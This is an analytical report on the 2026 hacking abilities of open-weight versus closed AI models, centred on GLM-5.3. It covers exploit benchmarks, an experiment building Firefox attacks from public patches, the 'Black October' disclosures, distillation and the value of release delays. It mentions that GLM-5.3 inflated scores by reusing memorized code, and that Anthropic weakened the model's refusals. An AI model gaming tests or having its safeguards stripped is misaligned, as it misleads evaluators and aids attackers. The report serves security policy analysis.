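But both open models had only caught up with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat those advances as quickly. At first it seemed they might not, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new open-weight model performed significantly below the latest closed ones. In August, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* still described the highest level of hacking ability as available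 only through OpenAI and Anthropic.

### GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights became public around August 28, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

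Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that involves known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* cautions that the score was not on the test's public leaderboard four days after the announcement, and that results can vary fivefold depending on how much information the model receives. Z.ai also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at carrying out the later stages of an attack, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

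Outside testers reached a similar conclusion. The table draws on Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*; Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*; and The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Tester | What it tested | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
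|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program | 4% | Mythos: 6%; Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
| CAISI | Hacking ability overall | Best open-weight model so far | About 4 months behind leading US models |

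The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent, the data would be consistent with GLM-5.3 being anywhere from 6 percentage points worse to 3 points better. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, says that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. That seems about right for writing exploits, but the evidence is thinner for whole attacks, because Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with a much newer model. Running GLM-5.3 on AISI's 32-step network, where Mythos Preview's results are known, would allow a direct comparison.

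Anthropic is a poor judge of a competitor because it gains if customers and governments distrust open models. But CAISI's four-month estimate supports Anthropic's assessment, because four months before late August is late April, and Mythos Preview dates from April.

Memorized code may inflate some of the scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing a program with a remembered copy exposes planted flaws much more easily than real ones, because the copy contains the real ones too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between open and closed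 models.

Z.ai's two-week wait gave its partners a short head start, but it couldn't produce lasting safeguards. The published version refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Anthropic found that it could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its other abilities. In the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can't take back an open release, so it should act on test results at a lower level of ability than it would for a closed model. By that standard, two weeks looks short for a model that nearly matched one Anthropic had limited to selected organisations.

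### The gap between a fix and its installation

Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on a problem that makes the delay before open-weight models catch up harder to use. Fixes to open-source programs usually appear in the public code before users receive the update. Attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong and target people who don't have the fix yet, which used to take an expert.

Epoch AI's researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public changes to the code since that version. It succeeded against all six releases between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could read files on the computer of someone who merely visited a web page. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000. The published fixes were not enough for an attack, so each time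 the model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired that flaw on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it.

The same approach failed on Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* also stresses that they worked in a specially prepared environment, so not every user of the model could repeat the result. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

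A fix in the public code doesn't protect anyone until it reaches users, and for a day or two it may help attackers more than defenders. In light of the experiment, Epoch AI advises software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and to avoid publishing several at once that an attacker could combine.

### "Black October"

Between October 16 and 23, researchers and companies disclosed a series of serious security problems, and people online began to call the month "Black October". Many feared that AI had started to overwhelm defenders. The most alarming was a pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites.

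*PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, follows five of the disclosures. The table adds what is known about AI's role in each.

| Disclosure | Known link to AI | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP | Defenders found them with closed models | Break-ins at 24 firewalls; many failed attempts |
| Critical flaws in GitLab, a platform for storing code | Hacktron credits a researcher with access to a frontier model | Attempts against an earlier flaw; none reported against the one fixed on October 21 |
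| A flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool | None known | CISA reports attacks, but few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex, software for home media servers | None known | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identity | None known | None confirmed |

The clearest link is to defenders' use of restricted models. A researcher at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol through one of OpenAI's programmes for defenders. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif had working exploits in early August, and that OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. Calif's discovery came before GLM-5.3's files were public, so that model can't have caused it. Plex had also published its fix by early August.

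Vetted access thus did what its supporters hoped, because defenders found a dangerous flaw first. But Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready, while volunteers were still doing much of the repair work. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the official announcement, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and soon millions. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution.

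Far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. On October 24 the PHP Foundation still knew of no successful attacks. Two days later the security firm Dream Research reported the firewall break-ins. Two of the 24 firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit, and nothing in its reported findings suggests that an open model was used.

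A small test suggests why open models may have played little part. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether five models, given a working exploit, could adapt it to another server, which an attacker must do for almost every target. Claude Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. The test covered one server and gave one result per model, so better instructions or more attempts might change the outcome. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. It also notes that criminals have other reasons to hold back: stolen data is hard to turn into money, and hackers risk prison.

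*Black October* was therefore mainly a wave of discoveries, and the label groups problems that have little in common. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that a rise in reported flaws doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. But the lack of evidence against open models is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

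### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

A few weeks before these events, Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's files in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an existing trend speeding up. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had visibly changed in the month after its release.

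He was arguing against much more pessimistic predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" undersold the coming disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period, and that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed the risk reasonably. His main argument was still that a flaw is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack, for example, also needs a website and someone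 to visit it.

The evidence so far counts against an immediate catastrophe, but it is a weak test of Lambert's original claim. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and by then large companies had already used restricted models to search their most important software for flaws. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers could have used it before any of the resulting repairs. Repairs to open-source software had been slow, though, so the head start may have mattered less there than Anthropic hoped.

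A month is also too short a trial, because an attacker needs time to learn a new model, choose victims and break into their systems. Lambert's prediction would be much better supported if serious incidents stayed near their earlier trend for a year after GLM-5.3's release. Even then, someone would have to account for defenders who used the same model to find and fix flaws.

### Copying a closed model

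A company can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Its model can learn how the stronger one approaches a problem, so the company doesn't have to discover the approach by trial and error.

American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this. Axios reported in June that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Similar performance alone is weak evidence of distillation, because two companies can reach the same score using different methods.

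People also disagree about how much of the original model's ability a distilled model gains. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 claimed that distilled models look comparable on some benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. Three months later, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Both views could be right if distillation works well for some skills and badly for others.

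A restriction should slow distillation, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use. With filters, a company that distills Fable 5 can still learn from its ordinary programming, but it gets few examples of exploits to train on. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at the skill Anthropic had tried hardest to withhold.

Z.ai's own account would explain GLM-5.3's gains without any access to Mythos. According to Axios, Z.ai built the model by training GLM-5.2 further, including practice at hacking tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai did not train a new model from scratch. The score on one exploit-writing test rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. If this account is complete, a developer with a good general model can close much of the gap through practice alone, and a ban on copying would not prevent it. However,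 any copying that went into GLM-5.2 would have carried over to GLM-5.3.

Resellers can weaken a restriction in two ways. A company that wants to distil a model can spread its questions over accounts that appear to belong to unrelated customers. Someone who only wants to use the model can buy access immediately instead of waiting for an open-weight model to match it. A developer may ban customers from certain countries, or companies owned from those countries, but the ban works only if the developer knows who is behind each account. The biology cases at Anthropic showed that a platform can hide its location and that one reseller's account can carry requests from a dozen customers.

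### What a delay is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that a restricted model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and that an open model of the same ability arrives five months later. If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, about 444 are left when the open model arrives (1,000 × 0.85⁵). If they repair 5% a month, about 774 are left (1,000 × 0.95⁵). How much the five-month delay helps therefore depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws.

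If 5% were repaired each month, it would take almost 16 months to get down to 444. Repairing three times as fast therefore has the same effect as about 11 months of extra delay, which no developer can guarantee while its competitors keep working. Funding the volunteers who maintain open-source software may improve safety more than a stricter limit on who can use the model.

Defenders would have made some of those repairs without the restricted model. If they would have fixed 5% a month with the models already on sale, early access accounts for only the other 330 repairs. If copying shortens the delay from eight months to five, about 170 more flaws are still open when it ends at the faster repair rate, and 110 more at 5% a month.

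New flaws also keep appearing as programmers write new code. If 50 arrive each month and defenders repair 5% of the 1,000 existing flaws each month, the total stays at 1,000 however long the delay lasts. If they repair 15% a month, the total falls to about 630 after five months and eventually levels off at 333.

Some defenders also had more time than others. The first Glasswing partners had almost five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's files were due, but the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic announced in June had less than three. A small hospital outside the programme had no early access and could benefit only when a supplier fixed a flaw and the hospital installed the update.

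Two cases in October show how unevenly people protect their machines. During the PHP alarm, the number of exposed machines that Wiz could see fell by about 67% in a week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Plex had offered its fix for more than two months, but attackers still found servers without it a day after a researcher publicly described the flaws.
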